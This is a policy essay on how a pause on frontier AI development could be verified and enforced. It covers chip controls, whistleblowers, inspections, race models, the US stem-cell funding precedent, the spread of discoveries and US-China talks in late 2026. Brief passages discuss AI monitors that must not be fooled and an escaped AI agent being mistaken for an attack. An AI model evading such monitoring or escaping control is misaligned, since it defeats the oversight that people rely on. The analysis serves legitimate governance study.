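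By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, according to sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet passed that year's. The day before, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, had put the chance of at least a couple of the proposed chip measures passing at up to 65%. Even a reliable location check would not show whether a chip was training a model.

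### Checking research that needs few chips

Chip inspections can't do much about research on small machines. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, and Scher (2026) knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Scher's paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research, most of which depend on people and records instead of hardware.

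Whistleblowers are among the most useful sources of evidence that a pause is being broken. Research projects need staff, and one worried employee can reveal a laboratory that satellites would miss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report fraud 10% to 30% of the money it collects as a result, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In May 2026 the Senate passed a similar scheme for chip smuggling, with the same percentages. For secret government projects, Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

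Inspectors could also interview researchers, as inspectors can already do at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Lie detectors would add little. If 20 out of 20,000 researchers were breaking the rules, a test that is right 90% of the time would correctly flag 18 of them, but it would also flag 1,998 innocent people. Scher thinks that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, however.

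Known AI companies can provide more evidence. They could keep records of their meetings, code and experiments for inspectors to examine, and several employees from different departments could certify that the company is doing no forbidden research. Auditors could work at the companies full time, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies could also register research plans in advance, but this would mainly prevent accidental violations, since anyone deliberately doing forbidden research would not register it.

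An AI system could examine a company's code and report only possible violations, so human inspectors would not see all of the company's trade secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure that the system examined all the code and that nobody could fool it. Inspectors could also check training runs on monitored clusters for new methods, to help enforce a rule like the MIRI draft's list of approved methods.

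Scher estimates that a ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and investors would obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. He thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers to monitor.

Monitoring that many people would be a serious intrusion. Some proposals involve software that records what researchers do on their work computers, or secure offices that ban personal phones. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression, or suppress legitimate research by applying the rules badly. Whistleblower schemes carry much less of this risk, so a drafter could begin with them and require a court's approval for searches.

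Open science would suffer even if every inspector behaved well. AI researchers often share unfinished code, and anyone can suggest improvements. If they had to submit high-risk results for review before publication, they would lose much of that informal collaboration. Automated reviews could be quick, but students and volunteers who can't afford a lawyer to tell them what is allowed would be the most likely to give up.

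Some of these methods will become less useful if AI systems take over the research. A secret project would then need fewer employees who might report it, and Scher expects it might eventually need only chips and a capable model. Governments could require every data centre to scan AI models' prompts and answers for signs of forbidden research, as AI companies already do for other kinds of misuse. But running a model takes so few chips that the scanning would have to cover almost every cluster, including those where universities and businesses now run open-weight models privately.

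## Different national rules and the spread of discoveries

A pause would probably begin with only some countries taking part, and inspectors can only check places whose governments let them in. Dangerous research might continue in the other countries or move there from those that paused. The results might then reach the countries that paused through published papers, downloadable models or the experience of people who change jobs. How much this would weaken a pause depends on whether rivals would continue the research and how easily AI discoveries spread across borders.

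### Why rivals might keep going

A common objection to a national pause is that rivals would carry on and win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled the pressure behind this objection. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

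score = c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model then looks for a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each of the n teams chooses

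s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but the cut only causes a disaster if the team does win. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win and so has less reason to be careful.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Enmity | What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
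| 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Everybody's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. This is a problem for inspections, which would show each country how far the others had come. However, the model doesn't include a way for teams to agree on a limit and check it, which is the purpose of inspections. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, merge their projects or agree to leave the equilibrium.

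The model also assumes that the first powerful AI decides everything, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that no team can withdraw. The last assumption matters most for a pause. Suppose there are two teams, with μ and e both 0.5. Each chooses s = 0.5 and has an even chance of winning, so it can expect 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375. If one team withdrew, the other could take complete precautions and still win, and the team that withdrew would get 0.5, which is more than it could expect from racing. But each team would prefer that the other withdraw, and with an enmity of 1 a team gains nothing by withdrawing.

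Other papers reach different conclusions about whether fear of a catastrophe would restrain anyone. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race as if the danger did not exist, however large it is, because coming second is very damaging when the winner gains a big advantage, and a player who waits still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. It argues that a country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race, and that the prize may be smaller than supporters of racing expect. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

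### Whether restraint needs a treaty

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, uses a simpler game to show how much depends on the size of the danger. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anybody builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs both players ten units instead. The average results for one player are:

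| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by doing whatever the other does. If each expects the other to hold back, neither has a reason to build, even without a treaty to enforce restraint.

The best choice depends on the chance of disaster, p. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p and holding back is worth 0, so building is better only if p is below 45%. If the rival is building anyway, joining in is worth −1 − 10p and holding back is worth −10, so joining in is better if p is below 90%. A player should therefore always build if p is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%. Grace made up the payoffs to illustrate the point, so these percentages are not estimates for real AI. But they show why two governments with the same interests could behave differently if one believed the risk was 10% and the other 60%. In that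 case, persuading a rival government of the danger might achieve more than offering it concessions.

Grace also gives an example in which a player should go slowly even though its opponent is racing. The opponent puts all its effort into capabilities, and the first player would have no chance of winning if it gave safety its full attention. But half of the benefit of its safety research reaches the opponent. This makes the opponent's AI much less dangerous, and the reduction in danger outweighs the lost chance of winning. A country that paused could likewise continue its safety research and publish the results, though the benefit would depend on whether its opponent used them.

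Grace argues from history that people often hold back from valuable technologies without an international agreement. For example, people around the world have been reluctant to clone humans or edit babies' genes, though no treaty organised this, and the Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes there. Grace thinks that countries reach similar rules because they have similar interests and because opinions spread between them. She adds that if only fear of China keeps the United States from regulating AI, China could propose that both slow down.

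Some of the technologies on Grace's list support her argument less well. France banned fracking, for example, while the United States used it to become the world's largest producer of natural gas. Human cloning offers a country no quick military or commercial advantage, whereas AI may offer both. Even treaties don't always stop a rival. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Still, the objection assumes that rivals will never stop, so Grace needs only to show that they sometimes do. Whether they would stop dangerous AI research depends mostly on how dangerous their leaders think AI is.

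### What happened when the United States limited stem-cell research

In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money to study existing cell lines (colonies of cells that laboratories keep alive), but not to create or study new ones. Private and state funding remained legal, and other countries had their own rules. The policy therefore shows what can happen when one leading country restricts a promising field and others don't.

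To measure the effect, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted how many later papers cited 16 important early papers on these cells each year, with separate counts for scientists in the United States and elsewhere. They did the same for early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field also began with a breakthrough in the United States in 1998, but the new policy did not affect it. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how the American position changed in the two fields to estimate what would have happened to stem-cell research without the policy.

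After the policy, American output was 35–40% below the expected level. The gap was widest in 2002 and 2003, at nearly 59%, and averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Much of the recovery came from scientists working around the restriction. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone fell much more. Research at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, partly because those universities could raise private money. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its scientists had to keep this research physically separate from anything federally funded, and setting up the laboratories and funding took several years.

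The estimate compares the United States with the rest of the world, so a boom abroad would look the same as an American decline. Output also fell in 2001, even though most of that year had passed before Bush announced the policy, so uncertainty after the 2000 election may also have discouraged scientists.

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and compared each group of countries' share with its share of two similar fields:

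| Where the authors worked | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| 10 countries with restrictive policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| 34 countries with permissive policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only 42 papers appeared in the five years after the field's founding paper in November 1998, so a steep early fall would barely show in a total that runs through 2010.

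The restrictive countries may be a better guide to an AI pause than the United States, because many of them made the research illegal instead of only refusing to fund it. Their share of the research was less than half their share in the comparison fields. National bans seem to have reduced research in those countries, while permissive countries did more than their usual share. These figures can't show how much of the research moved and how much would have happened abroad anyway, or whether the bans reduced the worldwide total.

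In the United States, the research that the policy targeted most directly, creating new cell lines, lost ground. This hardly affected the field's total output because such work made up less than a tenth of its papers, and Americans often did it with foreign partners. Vakili and colleagues found that American stem-cell scientists worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Some scientists in China, India and Brazil saw the American restrictions as an opportunity to enter a field that the United States might otherwise have dominated.

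### How AI research could move

A company that wanted to escape a limit on scale would need chips in another country, but its staff could stay in their own country and use them over the internet. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese organisations can rent, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An American company could likewise rent chips abroad to evade an American pause. A pause should therefore apply to a country's companies and citizens wherever the chips they use are, as the 2014 virus pause applied to federally funded laboratories abroad.

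Moving a very large training run to another country would be slow and conspicuous, because someone has to supply the chips and electricity. Research on better methods is much easier to move, since much of it needs only a few chips, which many universities in many countries can afford.

Method researchers would have little reason to leave under a pause limited to scale, since their work would remain legal. If the pause also covered methods, they might want to leave, but the stem-cell scientists showed that they wouldn't necessarily have to. A researcher could propose an idea, let a colleague abroad run the experiments, and help interpret the results. Preventing that would require a ban on helping foreign research, like the one in the MIRI draft, and the evidence of violations would mostly be in private conversations.

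The stem-cell figures suggest that the length of the pause matters. American output was lowest for about three years, while universities looked for money and built separate laboratories. A six-month pause might end before displaced researchers found work elsewhere, but a ten-year pause would give them plenty of time. AI companies already have money and foreign offices, so they could probably adapt faster than the universities did.

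### How discoveries cross borders

A published method can reach every country on the day its inventor posts it. Chinese developers used Muon, the training rule from the NanoGPT speedrun, to train two large models within a year of its release. Publication restrictions could slow this spread, but they would apply only in the countries that adopted them, and researchers in a paused country could still read foreign papers.

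Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its abilities without paying for the training, and the developer can't take it back. A country that banned large training runs would have to decide whether to let its people download foreign models that would have been illegal to train at home. If it did, its ban would do little to limit the abilities available there.

Staff who leave a laboratory take with them knowledge that never appears in papers, such as which experiments failed. All eight researchers who wrote the Transformer paper had left Google by 2023, and several had founded AI companies. A government could forbid such people to work for a foreign laboratory, but that would restrict where they may live and work, and many researchers at American companies are citizens of other countries.

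Theft can transfer either a method or a finished model. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The parameters of a finished model such as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion, would fit on a single portable drive at one byte each. Better security can prevent such theft without slowing anyone's research, so a country planning a pause has a good reason to improve security first.

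Distillation requires only access to a model's answers, which a rival can buy as any customer can. A company that stopped training would probably keep selling access to its existing models, so rivals could keep distilling them. But rivals would gradually run out of new things to learn, because those models would no longer be improving.

Some discoveries don't have to be shared or leaked to spread, because several groups are already trying similar ideas. Secrecy can't prevent independent rediscovery, and news that an approach works can speed it up by showing other groups where to look.

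### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The company revealed that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length, and it published graphs of o1's scores rising with more training and more time to think. But it kept the details of the training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

About ten weeks after o1 appeared, DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1, it released R1, which reasoned about as well. DeepSeek made the parameters available to download and published a paper on how it had trained the model. Researchers in the United States could learn from it immediately, and within days a group at Berkeley reported reproducing the effect in a very small model for about $30.

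OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek has said that R1 did not learn from reasoning copied from OpenAI. Even if OpenAI is right, copying probably doesn't fully explain R1, because DeepSeek had published research on reinforcement learning for mathematics seven months before o1 came out. But o1 clearly did provide public proof that the approach was worth a large investment.

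This case is a bad sign for a pause that relies on secrecy, since OpenAI withheld both the method and the model's reasoning but kept its lead for only about four months. A limit on training scale would not have helped much either, because DeepSeek's reinforcement learning added little compute and left the total well below the EU threshold. But this was only one discovery, and DeepSeek was an unusually strong follower, so four months may be close to the shortest time such a lead would last.

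More recent averages are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Both estimates depend on benchmark scores, which may overstate the ability of a model whose developer prepared it for the tests.

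### When the leader pauses

These lags make it possible to work out roughly what a leading country would lose by pausing alone. Suppose it is four months ahead and stops completely for twelve months. Progress can be measured in months at the leader's former pace, so a follower at half that pace makes six months of progress in a year. A follower that works without copying draws level after

time to draw level = lead / follower's pace

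where a pace of 1 means the leader's former pace.

| What the follower does | When it draws level | Its position when the leader resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Only copies, with a four-month delay | After 4 months | Level |
| Works alone at half the leader's former pace | After 8 months | 2 months ahead |
| Works alone at a quarter of that pace | Not during the pause | 1 month behind |
| Copies until it is level, then works alone at half pace | After 4 months | 4 months ahead |

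A follower that only copies the leader stalls four months into the leader's pause, because by then it has everything the leader knew when the pause began. A rival that depends on the leader's discoveries can therefore be less of a threat during a pause.

But copying helps a follower that can also invent. A half-pace follower that copied until it caught up would end the year four months ahead, compared with two months if good security stopped all copying. Once the leader resumed, it could also copy from the follower, so a lead gained during a pause might not last.

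A pause can slow AI down even if the leader loses its lead. Without a pause, the leader would have advanced by twelve months during the year. In the worst case in the table, the most advanced system at the end of the year is only four months beyond the leader's starting point, so the pause has delayed progress by eight months. Even a follower that kept up the leader's former pace throughout would reach each new level four months later than the leader would have. Someone who mainly fears that any developer will lose control of AI might accept losing the lead in exchange for such a delay, but someone who mainly fears a rival government with more powerful AI would probably refuse.

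The result is different if the leader stops only large-scale training and keeps improving its methods. *From AGI to ASI* attributes about 45% of the growth in effective compute to better methods, measured on a logarithmic scale. The leader would therefore keep moving at about 45% of its former pace, provided the cap on scale didn't slow its research. A follower moving at half that former pace would need about seven years to catch up. But a follower that kept buying chips and copied the leader's new methods might maintain the full pace, and it would then catch up in a little over seven months. Continued work on methods therefore protects the leader only if its rivals can't use the results.

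### How many countries have to take part

Large training runs require chips that only a few places can make, so a small group of countries could restrict much of the world's new supply. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands host most of the essential chip designers and manufacturers. Together they could refuse to sell large quantities to countries outside the pause. Those countries would keep the chips they already have, and the restriction would encourage them to develop their own. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC in November 2026 that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China's technology was "probably many years behind". If he is right, the chip-producing countries could enforce a pause of a few years more easily than one of several decades.

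An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the companies that can now train the most advanced models. The two governments could also press other countries to join by selling chips only to those that accept the rules. But they would first have to agree on what counts as equal limits. A cap on the size of each training run would be the same for both countries, while a freeze on the number of chips would preserve the American advantage indefinitely. China could reasonably see such a freeze as a form of export control.

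Small differences between national limits can matter too. Suppose one country caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and another at 10²⁵, and efficiency improves threefold each year in both. Developers in the stricter country would have to wait 2.1 years to build what developers in the other could build immediately, which is long enough for an ambitious company to move there. Rules can differ in other ways without causing this problem, as long as the largest run each country allows is about the same. For example, one country might license data centres and another might inspect them.

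Almost every country with a good university would have to join a ban on methods research. A country with few chips may not be able to use a new idea in a large model, but it can publish the idea. Everyone under the cap could then build better models with the compute they are allowed. If countries outside the ban produced a quarter of the world's improvements and shared them freely, the result would match the earlier example of a ban that stops three-quarters of improvements. Better methods would then take about eight years to offset a tenfold cut in the cap, which might be enough for a two-year pause but not for a twenty-year one.

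Grace's argument makes universal participation seem a little less unrealistic. Countries could adopt similar restrictions separately, as many did for cloning, without a world body to organise them. The same stigma could also discourage researchers in countries that had no law. But she was discussing work that scientists themselves might come to consider dangerous or shameful, and few people will be ashamed of small efficiency gains, such as making training 2% more efficient.

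A country could also use its market to influence developers abroad. If it banned the sale of any model trained above the limit, a foreign company that ignored the pause would lose customers there. This would matter more to a company that sells worldwide than to a government laboratory. To enforce the ban, officials would need reliable information about how much compute the developer had used.

### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

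The leading governments have begun to discuss AI risks but have not agreed to slow development. In September 2026 Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, which it could begin by itself, but no company can deliver cooperation between countries.

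Later that month, after President Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington, the two countries agreed to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House expected it to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily limited to systems far more capable than humans. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

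As of 11 November, the United States and China planned to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither measure limits training or research, but both could help with a later agreement. Two governments that want to restrict dangerous models would need tests they both trust. A warning channel might stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack.

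Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's official news agency described Xi's position more broadly, saying he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

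That wording leaves room for limits on development, but the American position does not. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he added that people had to watch it and be careful. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect competition between the two countries. He argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said people were already using in cyberattacks. In terms of Grace's game, the administration appears to believe that China will build whatever the United States does, and that the risk of disaster is low enough to justify racing.

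Some American politicians disagree. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In the passages that VOA quotes, Wang asked researchers to depart from the "default path" but did not ask for a pause.

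Chips remain the main obstacle to closer cooperation. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting did not resolve the dispute. An American pause that relied on chip controls would need China to trust that the controls were no longer a way to hold it back. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.
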